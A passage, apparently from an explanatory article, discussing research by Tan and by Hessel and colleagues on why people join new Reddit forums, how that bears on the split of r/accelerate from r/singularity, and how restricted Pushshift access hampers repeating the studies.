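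Tan's work on individuals fits the founders' account less well. He compared early members of new forums with similarly active people who didn't join, and the votes their posts had received in the parent forum made no detectable difference. If people left because a forum had turned against them, those with poor scores should have been the first to go. The best predictor of joining early was posting in many different forums. However, these results are averages over thousands of subreddits, few of which are likely to have begun with a quarrel, so r/accelerate may be an exception.

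Neither study covered r/accelerate or the recent history of r/singularity, since Hessel and colleagues' data end in 2014 and Tan's in 2017. Repeating the studies would be harder now because both relied on Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts and comments. Create and Grow notes that access to Pushshift has been restricted since Reddit changed its rules for outside software in 2023.
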